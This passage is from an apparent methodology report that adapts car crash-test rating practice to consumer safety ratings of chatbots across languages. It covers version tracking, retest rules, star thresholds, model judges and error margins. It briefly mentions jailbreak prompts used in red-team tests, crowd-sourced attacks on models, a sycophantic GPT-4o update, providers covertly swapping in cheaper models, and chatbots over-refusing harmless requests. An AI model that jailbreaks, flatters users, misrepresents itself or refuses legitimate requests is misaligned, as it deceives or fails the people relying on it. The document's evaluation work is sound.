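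Ramagwede can warn a car maker before the crash because he already has the car. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could use the same warning to change the product, so an AI tester should collect the chatbot's answers before giving notice. If a developer offers a model for testing before its release, the tester can repeat a random sample of the prompts on the public version before publishing the results.

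Sales are harder to establish for AI than for cars. Euro NCAP can look up car registrations, but chatbots have no equivalent register, and download counts for open-weight models mostly reflect developers rather than customers. A short survey asking people which app they use would be a better guide. Because this selection method deliberately favours cheap products, the average result is a poor measure of the market as a whole.

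### Two stars for the Chery Tiggo 7 Pro

In 2026 Global NCAP gave the Chery Tiggo 7 Pro sold in South Africa two stars for adult protection and judged its footwell and bodyshell unstable. It didn't run the side pole test because side head protection wasn't standard. Chery had been publicising crash-test results from elsewhere, and Global NCAP objected that these were "not relevant to the models available in South Africa".

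Much of the confusion arose because several versions share the Tiggo 7 name. According to the Automobile Association, Global NCAP tested the Tiggo 7 Pro Distinction, a previous-generation car still on sale. The cheapest car of the current generation, the Tiggo 7 Prime, lacks the same safety features. Chery's publicity featured the five-star Euro NCAP rating of another version, the Tiggo 7 CSH. Ramagwede told van de Putte that Chery began this publicity because it knew a bad result was coming. His evidence is the timing, which suggests that motive but doesn't prove it.

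Australians could buy a car with the same name as the one in the South African test. ANCAP's *Chery Tiggo 7 Pro*, a report by the Australasian programme, gives it 88% for adult protection and lists side head airbags, a centre airbag and a driver's knee airbag as standard. ANCAP also found the car's passenger compartment stable. South African buyers got less standard equipment under the same name, but these findings don't show that Chery built a weaker body for South Africa, because the two programmes used different frontal crashes.

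Other models follow the same pattern. For example, the entry-level Chery Tiggo 4 has seven airbags in Australia and two in South Africa, according to MyBroadband's *Top-selling Chinese car gets 2-star safety rating in South Africa*.

Chery still cited foreign ratings despite the dispute. According to the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), a Chery manager said after a public crash test in China in October 2026 that the Tiggo 7 family had five stars from the Chinese, European, Australasian and South-East Asian programmes. The car in ASEAN NCAP's *Result Announcement of Chery iCAUR V23 TIGGO 7 PHEV* (2025) was a plug-in hybrid with eight standard airbags, so a South African with an entry-level Tiggo 7 would learn little from that car's five stars.

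An AI company can do the same thing by quoting a model family's English safety results when it sells an app in Burmese. A tester can make this harder by printing the country, language and version next to the grade, so that anyone who quotes only the grade has visibly left out those details.

### When a rating can cover another product

Crash testers let some results carry over between models and regions. *Chery Tiggo 4 Pro receives five-star ANCAP safety rating* (2025) reports that ANCAP gave the car five stars using crash results from the larger Tiggo 7 Pro. The two cars share a platform. Euro NCAP can reuse an ANCAP rating in Europe, but only after repeating the offset frontal crash, the side crash and the child-seat checks. It also repeats tests of anything specific to a region, such as a camera that reads speed-limit signs.

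A chatbot's language is specific to a region in the same way. If the same hosted model serves Kenya and Nigeria, English results from one country may be a fair guide to the other, but Swahili and Hausa each need their own test.

ASEAN NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings* sets out when different versions of a car can share a rating. If a version's weight is within 10% of the tested car's, the maker usually needs no extra crash data. If the difference is between 10% and 20%, the maker must supply its own crash data, and above 20% the version must pass further official crash tests. A hybrid can't use a petrol car's result without a new frontal crash test. "Corporate twins", which are the same car sold under different brands, can share a rating if they match in everything related to safety. If they differ slightly, ASEAN NCAP tests the one with the lowest basic safety specification or the poorer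 performance.

The rule for twins also works well for AI models. If a supplier sells one chatbot to six banks and only the name and colours differ, the six versions are twins. If one bank has switched off a filter, the tester should test that bank's version or rate it separately.

The weight limits don't carry over to AI models. Engineers know roughly how extra mass affects a crash, but nobody can say how much fine-tuning is harmless, and Hawkins and colleagues found that its effects vary between models and languages. Euro NCAP's limit on differences in results is more useful. Under its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a version shares the rating if its test scores are within 10% of the tested car's and its overall rating is at least as good. An AI tester can likewise compare the answers of two versions instead of guessing from their components how they will behave.

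ASEAN NCAP also accepts "the same or a later version" of the automatic-braking software it tested. AI testers should not copy this rule, because a later version of a model can be worse. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter and agree with people far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

### How a car rating expires

Euro NCAP tells consumers that a rating lasts six years, but under its protocol a rating runs to the end of the three-year period in which the car earned it and then for two more periods. A rating earned in January 2026 therefore lasts almost nine years and one earned in December 2028 lasts about six, because both expire at the end of 2034. Euro NCAP explains that ratings expire because safety standards have moved on, even if the car hasn't changed.

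A change to the car can end the rating sooner. Every 12 months the maker has to confirm that the hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would still meet the requirements. If it doesn't, Euro NCAP suspends the rating. The maker should send details of a facelift, a restyling partway through a model's life, about four months ahead. If it sends nothing, Euro NCAP may assume the new version falls short.

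ASEAN NCAP ratings last at most six years and are reviewed at random during that time. The programme checks that the basic safety equipment is still fitted and asks for sales figures backed by outside evidence, for example from the company that supplies the radar for automatic braking. An AI tester could ask for similar evidence from the company that hosts a chatbot's model, since the host knows which model it has been running.

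When a rating ends early, ASEAN NCAP publishes the last serial number it covers. One entry in Latin NCAP's *All results* lists separate serial numbers and build dates for factories in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia. A used-car buyer can check the car's serial number to see whether the rating applies.

### What a chatbot's version record should contain

A chatbot's name is a poor way to identify the system being tested. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) followed six model names for two months and collected 69,600 observations of a label that OpenAI provides to identify the configuration behind an answer. No name consistently identified one configuration, even when it included a fixed date. A new label doesn't necessarily mean the answers are less safe, since it may reflect only a change in the servers. But a tester who records just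 the name can't later establish which system gave the answers.

A usable record needs at least these entries:

| Part of the product | What to record |
|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, name, size and release |
| Fine-tuned weights | A hash of the file, or the supplier's version number |
| Compression | How many bits store each parameter, and whether anyone removed some |
| System prompt | The full text and the date it took effect |
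| Filters | Name, version and cut-off, for requests and for answers |
| Tools and settings | Web search, document search, memory, randomness and reasoning level |
| Route | App and subscription plan, or programming interface |
| Language and country | The variety used in the prompts, and where the account is |
| Date | First and last day of testing |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely. The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the customer, that the company puts before every conversation.

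An outsider can fill in the last three rows and part of the row on tools and settings. The company has to supply the rest, and where it refuses, the tester should publish "not disclosed". Euro NCAP already publishes the software version of each car it tests.

### The app, the programming interface or the weights

The public app is what customers use, with its system prompt and filters. A programming interface, or API, lets a tester's software send requests directly to a hosted model. If the model is open-weight, the tester can also download the weights and run the model.

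Testers often prefer the API because it is fast. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports that most evaluations of health advice use it, although it doesn't fully reproduce the consumer app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by sending the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the consumer app, five times each, starting every question in a new chat.

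Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the apps, and the answers were more consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding leaked or published system prompts and changing the API settings to reproduce the apps' behaviour didn't reliably close the gap.

The researchers tested knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, so the size of the gap between the app and the API on dangerous requests is still unknown. The gap could even be reversed, because an app may have filters that the API lacks. The researchers also couldn't be certain that the app and the API used exactly the same model.

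Testing through the app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate one pass through the 2,514 Indonesian prompts would take about 50 hours. App testing also can't show which part of the product caused a bad answer, and a new account with no history may get different answers from one that somebody has used for a year.

An API test misses whatever the app adds, and it may cover more than one model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how a provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, and offers a statistical test that detects this from the text of the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows how to detect changes to a model inexpensively by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Sending one token and receiving one can reveal a change as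 small as one step of fine-tuning. But the method requires the API to disclose those probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable APIs on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, disclosed them.

A tester who has a model's weights knows exactly which model gave the answers and can repeat the test years later. But a bank may have compressed the model, added instructions and put a filter in front of it, and testing the weights alone does not reveal these changes.

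For a consumer rating, the result should come from testing the app. The API is useful for larger runs if the tester repeats a sample of the prompts in the app, and access to the weights helps the tester find the cause of a problem. None of these three kinds of access shows how carefully a company works. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least to be able to run their own queries on a system. They add that such tests can't establish developers' intentions or whether the developers followed good practice.

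### When to test again

Crash testers have an easier task here, because a sold car largely stays as tested. Euro NCAP tells owners that if a rating expires, cars built while it was valid keep it. A hosted chatbot can change for every customer overnight, and nobody can keep using the version that earned the old rating. The difference is shrinking, since cars now receive software updates too. A downloaded model is as fixed as any car, but most people use hosted products.

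A tester could adopt the following rule:

- **New weights or a new base model:** repeat the full test in every rated language. The old rating ends on the day of the change.
- **A changed filter, system prompt or level of compression:** repeat a fifth of the prompts, chosen at random beforehand. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, repeat the full test.
- **No known change:** run the same short test every month.
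- **Six months since the last full test:** run it again.

The intervals are a matter of judgement. Six months is short compared with six years, but a developer can adapt a model in weeks. To keep its rating, the company should have to announce changes in advance, as car makers do before a facelift. The monthly test is meant to detect changes that companies don't announce.

Suppose a bank in Surabaya has a chatbot that answers in Indonesian and Javanese. In January, a tester sends it 1,000 prompts in each language through the bank's app. The chatbot gives unsafe answers to 6% of the Indonesian prompts and 11% of the Javanese prompts. The tester sets aside 200 of the prompts in each language for a monthly test. In January, these produced 12 unsafe answers in Indonesian and 22 in Javanese.

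On 3 March the bank's supplier moves the chatbot to a newer base model and fine-tunes it on the same banking data. The name and the app stay the same, and the supplier doesn't tell the bank. On 28 March the short test finds 9 unsafe answers in Indonesian and 38 in Javanese.

Chance could easily explain the drop from 12 to nine. For Javanese, a rough calculation treats the January rate of 11% as exact. The typical random variation in the number of unsafe answers is then

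√(200 × 0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 4.4

Chance would rarely move the count by more than twice that, or about nine answers, but the count has risen by 16. The tester suspends the rating and asks what has changed, and the supplier names the new base model. In the full test that follows, the unsafe-response rate is 5% in Indonesian and 18% in Javanese. The tester publishes both figures and marks the January result as valid until 2 March.

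For 25 days, customers had been relying on a rating of an earlier version of the chatbot. With a few weeks' notice, the tester could have examined the new version before anyone used it, so the bank should require such notice in its contract with the supplier. The monthly test can also miss small changes. If the Javanese rate had risen only from 11% to 14%, the tester would have expected about 28 unsafe answers, which could occur by chance even if the rate had not changed. The full test in July, with five times as many prompts, would have been much more likely to detect the increase.

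## Designing the test and turning results into a rating

The tester in Surabaya found that the bank's chatbot answered unsafely 5% of the time in Indonesian and 18% of the time in Javanese. Someone choosing between chatbots would want a single grade. Crash testers have decades of practice turning long lists of measurements into a few stars, and their rules for doing so can matter as much as the crash, because a car can collect enough points for three stars and still get none.

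### From crash to points

For cars tested from July 2022, Global NCAP (2021) assesses adult protection with two crashes. In the first, part of the car's front hits a crushable barrier at 64 km/h. In the second, a barrier on wheels hits the car from the side.

For each measurement from the dummies, the rules set a strict limit and a loose one. A reading within the strict limit earns four points for that part of the body, a reading beyond the loose limit earns none, and anything in between earns points in proportion. In the frontal crash, the limits for the chest are 22 mm and 42 mm of rib compression. If the ribs compress by x mm, then

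points = 4 × (42 − x) / (42 − 22)

so a compression of 32 mm earns two points. The limits come from injury research. At 22 mm, the risk of a serious chest injury is about 5%. At the loose limit for the head, the risk of a serious head injury is about 20%.

Each crash is scored on four parts of the body, for up to 16 points. If several measurements cover the same part, only the worst one counts. In the frontal crash, the score is based on the driver or front passenger, whichever is worse protected. Seat-belt reminders can add two points, so the maximum across both crashes is 34.

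Inspectors then examine the wreck and take points off, with no limit on the number of deductions. The chest score loses one point if the passenger compartment has become unstable, and two if the shoulder belt pulled with more than 6 kilonewtons of force. The foot score loses a point if the footwell ruptured, and each door that opened during the crash takes off another point.

Global NCAP normally runs each crash test only once, and its point deductions partly make up for the crashes it doesn't run. An unstable passenger compartment may collapse further in a slightly harder crash, even if the dummy was well protected in the test. Inspectors also check the dashboard 50 mm above and below the place where the dummy's knees hit it, because a taller or shorter driver's knees would hit it somewhere else. An AI tester seldom needs to estimate the results of untested cases like these, because rewording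 a request and sending it again takes almost no time or money.

The total gives a provisional number of stars: one for 4 points, two for 10, three for 16, four for 22 and five for 27. From three stars upwards, the car also has to meet equipment requirements. These cover seat-belt reminders, side head protection, pedestrian protection and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. Three further rules can then lower the result:

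- If a reading for a vital part of the body, such as the head or chest, goes beyond the loose limit, the car loses all its points.
- If a vital part has no points left after deductions, the car can get at most one star.
- If the frontal and side scores differ by more than 35%, the car loses a star.

Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa* describes a case where the first rule determined the result. The dummy's chest reading in the side crash exceeded the maximum, so the car got zero points for adult protection.

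### Why the Citroën ë-C3 got no stars

The Indian-built Citroën ë-C3, a small electric car, kept its points. The fact sheet Global NCAP's *Citroën ë-C3* (2024) gives it 7.314 for the frontal crash and 13.546 for the side crash, or 20.86 in all. That is well above the 16 points needed for three stars. The car lost all three in these steps:

| Finding | Stars still possible |
|---|---|
| 20.86 points | 3 |
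| No stability control or side head protection, and inadequate seat-belt reminders | 2 |
| No points for the front passenger's chest | 1 |
| Frontal and side scores too far apart | 0 |

The scores in the two crashes differed by 6.232 points, or 39% of the 16 points available in each. The chest result had already limited the car to one star, and the rule about this difference removed that star. With a slightly better chest result, the car would have kept one star. Adding the missing equipment would still have left it with zero, because of the chest result and the difference between the crashes.

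Buyers could easily have missed this. Global NCAP's press release, *Stellantis zeroes out on safety with Citroën ë-C3* (2024), attributes the zero to poor chest protection. *Every Indian car tested by Global NCAP under new protocols* (RS, 2025) attributes it instead to the lack of stability control, the seat-belt reminders and pedestrian protection, although those failings alone would have left the car with two stars. An AI tester could avoid such confusion by publishing a table like the one above with every rating, which would also show the developer what to fix first.

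The rule on the difference between crash scores can give a car a better rating for protecting people less well. If the ë-C3 had scored 12.9 points in the side crash instead of 13.5, the difference would have been within the 35% limit and the car would have got one star. Global NCAP's *Assessment Protocol Adult Occupant Protection* (2025) raises the limit to 40%, which the ë-C3 would have met, but the same problem remains for cars near the new limit.

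AI testers should avoid copying this rule. A developer could escape a penalty for a large difference in safety between English and Javanese by making the English version less safe. A minimum standard for Javanese does not create that incentive.

### When the rules get stricter

Points and stars can differ widely under these rules, as five cars from the Indian market show:

| Car | Points out of 34 | Stars for points alone | Stars awarded |
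|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Amaze | 27.85 | 5 | 2 |
| Kia Carens | 22.07 | 4 | 3 |
| Citroën ë-C3 | 20.86 | 3 | 0 |
| Maruti Suzuki Ciaz | 20.86 | 3 | 1 |
| Maruti Suzuki Celerio | 18.04 | 3 | 3 |

The Amaze protected its dummies much better than the Celerio did, but it got fewer stars. Global NCAP wants to reward equipment that prevents crashes as well as equipment that protects people in them, and the Amaze lacked standard stability control. That is a defensible choice, but a buyer who sees only the stars would wrongly conclude that the Celerio is safer in a crash.

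The Honda Amaze had earned four stars under the previous rules, which awarded points only for the frontal crash. According to Global NCAP (2024), Honda had not added safety features before the new test, so the stricter rules are probably why the car's rating fell to two stars.

The Kia Carens fell even further, but its case is harder to interpret. In 2022 it got three stars in what Autocar India says was Global NCAP's last test under the old rules. Under the new rules it got zero, because the readings for the driver's neck were too high. But the frontal crash was no faster than before, and Global NCAP's *Kia Carens* (2022) had rated the neck protection as good. Kia had changed the car's structure between the two tests, so the tighter protocol can't explain the zero by itself.

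Kia then improved the restraint systems, and the car got three stars in another test. Global NCAP's *Kia Carens* (2024) lists 6.069 points for the frontal crash and the maximum 16 for the side crash. The total is just enough for four stars, but the large difference between the two scores would lower the rating by one star, consistent with the result. The bodyshell was still unstable. Global NCAP published serial numbers for both versions, so owners can check whether they have a three-star Carens or a zero-star one.

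An AI tester who changes the prompts or the score needed for each star will face the same problem. Each rating should state the edition of the test, and the tester should run both the old and new editions on a few unchanged products. Downloaded models suit this well because they stay fixed. If one drops from four stars to two under the new edition, the tester can show that the drop came from the change in the test and that the developer did not make the model worse.

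### Deciding what counts as harm

Crash testers can use much the same list of injuries in every country, because a broken rib is the same injury anywhere. AI testers, however, need to find out which answers do harm in the place where people will read them.

IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, did this for cultural bias in nine Asian countries in 2024. Partner institutes found experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. In online workshops, the experts used the categories of an existing bias test and their own experience to agree on the three most pressing kinds of bias in their country.

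Their choices varied a great deal. The Indonesian group chose religion, socio-economic status and geography. The Indian group chose gender, religion and caste, and the South Korean group chose gender, geography and physical appearance. Caste and physical appearance were not among the shared categories, so a tester using one list for the whole region would have missed both. No group put disability or sexual orientation in its top three. That may reflect real priorities, but it may also reflect who took part, since there were only about six experts per country. IMDA recommends further research with more experts.

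A consumer rating also has to cover fraud, self-harm, medical advice and other dangers. Helplines, hospitals and consumer-protection agencies could tell a tester which scams are common and which medicines people misuse. For each kind of harm, the tester should write down in advance what makes an answer unacceptable, as Global NCAP sets its limits before a crash test.

### Attacks that people submit

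At the main event in November 2024, 54 experts tried to draw biased answers from four models: SEA-LION, Claude 3.5, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1. They worked in English and in their own languages, and the organisers told them to write as ordinary users, without malicious intent. Of the 2,209 answers they submitted, trained annotators using a guide to borderline cases accepted 1,335 as biased.

In 86% of the accepted cases, one prompt was enough to get a biased answer. Flattering questions worked especially well, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted cases. IMDA notes that the participants' language skills affected this figure, so it doesn't show that the models were more than twice as likely to give biased answers in those languages.

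None of these figures is an unsafe-response rate, because participants submitted only the answers they thought were biased and the published counts leave out failed attempts. The exercise gives testers good categories and prompts, but they can compare models only after every model has answered the same fixed set of prompts.

GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes a competition that the mobile operators' trade body ran with Zindi, an online community of data scientists. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks on AI models, and the organisers had to discard most of these attacks. They first checked that each submission was complete and used a supported language and model. They then removed duplicates by comparing meanings across languages, so that nobody could fill the test with copies of one trick.

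Several model judges scored the remaining attacks on a 20-point scale. The score depended on whether the attack was valid and had made the tested model fail, whether the participant had classified it correctly, and how original and culturally specific it was. An attack also had to work consistently when the organisers repeated it. Only 4,216 attacks were left, about one in ten.

This filtering removes flukes, but it also makes the test unsuitable as the sole basis for a rating. All the attacks had already worked against at least one model, so the models that participants attacked may look worse than others that are no safer. Swahili accounts for a third of the attacks and Akan for 3.2%, or about 135, which is too few for a precise result. GSMA also mentions no check by native speakers, and using several model judges helps less if they all make the same mistakes in Akan. A tester could use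 these attacks as a separate, harder test alongside a main set of ordinary prompts.

### One test in ten languages

Translating one test into several languages makes the results easier to compare, because every version contains the same requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, and government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part.

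The English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, which testers call jailbreaking. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts across Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the machine translations. For some languages, the participants translated only part of the set.

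The Canadian team's work on Cantonese shows why a correct translation may not be enough. The translation software kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite a lot of its output. The team wrote the prompts in the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful there.

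Vij and colleagues report that, averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, but they don't say which was which. Results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. Privacy was an exception to the general pattern because both models did worse in English than in their best other language, which a tester who assumed English was always the safest would have missed.

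These results are useful mainly as a guide to method. Both models are now old, and two models can't represent a market.

### Asking more than once

The joint exercise used one answer to each prompt. The organisers had run the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and had found the results consistent enough. Using one answer is reasonable for an average over hundreds of prompts, because random variations largely cancel out. But the average can hide prompts that a model answers safely in one run and unsafely in another.

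People who want help with fraud are likely to try again if a chatbot refuses. If the chatbot has a 10% chance of answering a certain request unsafely, independently each time, someone who asks five times has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one unsafe answer.

A tester could collect five answers to each prompt and use several wordings for the most serious requests. It could then publish the share of all answers that were unsafe and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer. The first figure describes ordinary use, and the second is closer to what a persistent user could get.

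### Judging the answers

Five answers to each of 500 prompts in five languages make 12,500 answers, far more than most small organisations can read. A model judge can grade them quickly, but the tester has to know how often the judge is wrong in each language.

In the joint exercise, people checked the verdicts of a third model that acted as judge. They disagreed with it most often in Japanese (18.9% of verdicts), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, which included Swahili and Malay, they disagreed with no more than 5% of verdicts. A language's number of speakers or amount of training text would have been a poor guide to whether the judge could be trusted in it.

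The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one example, someone had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped the user go ahead. For Cantonese, the Canadian reviewers also found that the judge accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas as long as they didn't include detailed steps.

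Human verdicts have weaknesses too. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Two people should therefore judge the difficult cases independently, and the tester should publish how often they disagree.

A disagreement rate of 15% is serious when a typical unsafe-response rate is about the same size. Suppose a judge marks 60 of 500 Telugu answers (12%) as harmful, and human reviewers would disagree with 75 of its 500 verdicts. If all 75 were harmful answers the judge missed, the true rate would be 27%. If the judge was wrong about all 60 answers it marked and missed 15 harmful ones, the true rate would be 3%.

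Reading a sample narrows this range. Suppose native speakers read all 60 marked answers and confirm that 54 are harmful. They also read 100 of the other 440, chosen at random, and find five harmful ones, which suggests that the judge missed about 22 in all. The corrected estimate is (54 + 22) / 500, or about 15%. The reviewers have read 160 answers instead of 500, but finding five in a sample of 100 still leaves considerable uncertainty.

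The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, also recommends checking model judges separately for each language. It advises testers to report results by language, type of harm and disagreement between judges, and not to rely on one combined score. The guidance covers weapons and cyberattacks, but its advice applies equally well to a bank's chatbot.

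### Grades already in use

Of three existing schemes that a tester could follow for the final grade, AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest to a crash rating because it grades AI systems by their answers to a set of prompts. Version 1.0 has five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based mostly on how a system's share of harmful answers compares with a reference system's. The tester therefore does not have to decide how much harm is acceptable in absolute terms, but the meaning of a grade can change when the reference system changes.

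Language coverage is a bigger problem for smaller markets. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AILuminate covered 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese in July 2026. MLCommons planned to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but its list did not include Indonesian, Burmese or Swahili.

Common Sense Media rates products on five levels of risk: minimal, low, moderate, high and unacceptable. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that researchers consider how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A negligible harm never counts as more than a low risk, even if it is expected to happen. A severe harm counts as a high risk even if it is unlikely, and as an unacceptable risk if it is any more likely than that. Common Sense Media doesn't average the results to get the overall rating, because good results in other areas could then make up for life-threatening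 failures.

Global NCAP deliberately does not weigh a life-threatening injury more heavily than a disabling one. An AI tester has a stronger reason to consider severity, because one prompt set may cover both ethnic stereotypes and instructions for self-harm. Common Sense Media relies on expert judgement rather than a fixed formula, so another team could rate the same answers differently. A formula would be easier for a developer to check when disputing a rating.

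The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. In the 2025 editions, outside experts gave leading AI developers letter grades in areas such as risk assessment and governance. These grades can help someone decide how far to trust a company's promises, but a customer in Surabaya can't use them to judge whether a bank's app is safe in Javanese, because the bank's supplier may have fine-tuned the model and changed its filters.

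A grade means little without the name of the scheme that awarded it, as with the foreign ratings that Chery quoted. ASEAN NCAP (2025) gave the Suzuki Fronx five stars, while the Australasian programme gave a car of the same name barely one, according to Global NCAP's *Impact 1*.

### Five languages and one grade

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A tester sends a chatbot 500 prompts in each of five languages and counts one answer to each. The chatbot answers unsafely at these rates:

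| Language | Unsafe answers | Rate | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4% | 60% |
| B | 30 | 6% | 20% |
| C | 60 | 12% | 10% |
| D | 100 | 20% | 6% |
| E | 140 | 28% | 4% |

The tester gives five stars for a rate below 5%, four for a rate from 5% to just under 10%, three below 20%, two below 30%, one below 40% and none above that. The same results can then produce four different ratings:

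| Rule | Rate used | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by users | 7.1% | 4 |
| Simple average | 14% | 3 |
| Worst language | 28% | 2 |
| Simple average, but at most one star if any language exceeds 25% | 14% and 28% | 1 |

The weighted average best describes the typical conversation, but it gives a developer little reason to improve language E. Even if the rate in E rose from 28% to 90%, the weighted average would be only 9.6% and the chatbot would keep its four stars. The simple average would rise to 26.4%, which would reduce the rating to two stars.

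The worst-language rule protects speakers of E and works like the separate minimum scores in car ratings. *Fact Sheet 2 Tests Scores Weightings* (2023), on the Australasian programme, lists five-star minimums of 80% for adult protection and 80% for child protection. However, a company could raise its rating by blocking language E, which might push E's speakers towards a less safe product. The tester should therefore choose the languages based on what people use, and mark a blocked language as "not available" instead of ignoring it.

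There is less need to combine results across languages than across crash types. Any driver may have a frontal or a side crash, so both results matter to the same person, whereas someone who speaks only Javanese gains nothing from safe answers in Indonesian. The main label should therefore show a rating for each language. For buyers who need one grade, such as a ministry choosing a chatbot for the whole country, the worst-language rule is the simplest and the hardest to misunderstand.

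### How narrow a star can be

With a different set of 500 similar prompts, the chatbot would have had slightly different results. For a rate near 10%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 percentage points either way. A measured rate of 10% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7.4% and 12.6%. That range is more than five points wide, so star bands of two or three points would mostly reward luck. Even with wider bands, a product close to a limit can land on either side of it.

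For example, the margin of error is about 1.7 points for language A's 4% and 2.1 points for language B's 6%. A gets five stars and B gets four, but the difference could be due to chance.

To halve the margin of error, the tester needs four times as many prompts. Repeating the same 500 prompts reduces only the error from variation in the model's answers to each prompt. The added prompts must also ask different questions, since 500 rewordings of 50 questions contain much less information than 500 separate questions. Dividing a test into categories makes each category's result less certain. With 100 prompts per kind of harm, the margin on a result near 10% is almost six percentage points.

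The tester could save money by using extra prompts only where they could change the rating. Language E's 28% has a margin of 3.9 points, so its true rate could be just below the 25% limit in the fourth rule. If the tester sends 500 new prompts in E and the combined rate is still 28%, the margin shrinks to 2.8 points. The whole range is then above 25%, and the tester can defend the one-star rating. The tester should announce this procedure beforehand so that no developer can claim the extra prompts were meant to find a worse result.

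These margins account only for random variation in which prompts were chosen. They don't account for errors such as a judge misreading Telugu or a list of harms omitting caste, and they don't show whether a lower rate means less harm in real life.

### Refusals and nonsense

A chatbot that refused every request would be useless, but it would get five stars under all four rules. The Indonesian test had the same weakness.

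The remedy is a second set of prompts that sound risky but are harmless. A borrower might ask how to report a loan app that threatens her family, or a farmer might ask how to keep pesticide away from his children. Native speakers need to write these prompts, because the words that trigger a filter differ between languages. The set should also include harmless questions about religion, ethnicity and politics, since a cautious developer might block those topics entirely.

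The tester should use these refusals to cap the number of stars, rather than subtract them from the safety score or average the two results. Subtracting or averaging would let a developer make up for dangerous answers by being more helpful elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that refuses more than 10% of harmless requests in a language could get at most three stars for that language, and one that refuses more than 30% could get at most one. With 200 harmless prompts, the margin of error near 10% is about four percentage points, so the tester should use extra prompts here too when a result is close to the limit.

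Answers that make no sense need their own label. In the joint exercise, one model answered a Telugu question about a Japanese man's family in a mix of Telugu and English that the reviewers could hardly understand. Such an answer may be harmless, but counting it as safe would reward a model for not knowing the language. Vij and colleagues required an acceptable answer to be relevant as well as safe, and during the exercise they added a "not applicable" label for unclear cases.

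Polite refusals can be hard to recognise. The reviewers found that models tended to avoid a direct "no" in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi. In Cantonese, they sometimes offered a legal alternative without mentioning the harmful request. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count these answers as compliance.

A refusal can be dangerous, for example when a teenager writes that he wants to kill himself and a chatbot says it can't discuss the subject. Common Sense Media currently expects products to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. Testing against that standard in Javanese requires many prompts, because if a chatbot detects 95 out of 100 disclosures, the margin of error is about four points and its true rate could be as low as 91%.

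## Checking whether a good rating means less harm

A tester who has followed these rules knows how often a chatbot answers a list of prompts badly, but not whether people who use a five-star chatbot come to less harm than people who use a two-star one. Crash testers faced a similar problem, because measurements from a dummy may not predict a real driver's injuries. Researchers partly addressed it by comparing star ratings with police records of real crashes.

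### Two cars in one crash

Comparing deaths per registered car at each star level would be misleading, because if careful drivers prefer well-rated cars, those cars will have fewer deaths even if they protect people no better. Lie and Tingvall (2002) avoided much of this problem in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* by looking only at crashes between two cars. Both drivers went through the same collision, so each car served as a control for the other.

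The researchers took Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000 and grouped the cars by star rating. For each group they counted the crashes that severely injured or killed both drivers (x₁), only the driver of the car in that group (x₂), or only the other driver (x₃). The relative risk is then

R = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃)

A value below 1 means drivers in the group fared better than the people they collided with. Crashes that hurt nobody drop out of the formula, which helps because the police usually have no data on them.

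| Cars | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | R | R without weight effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
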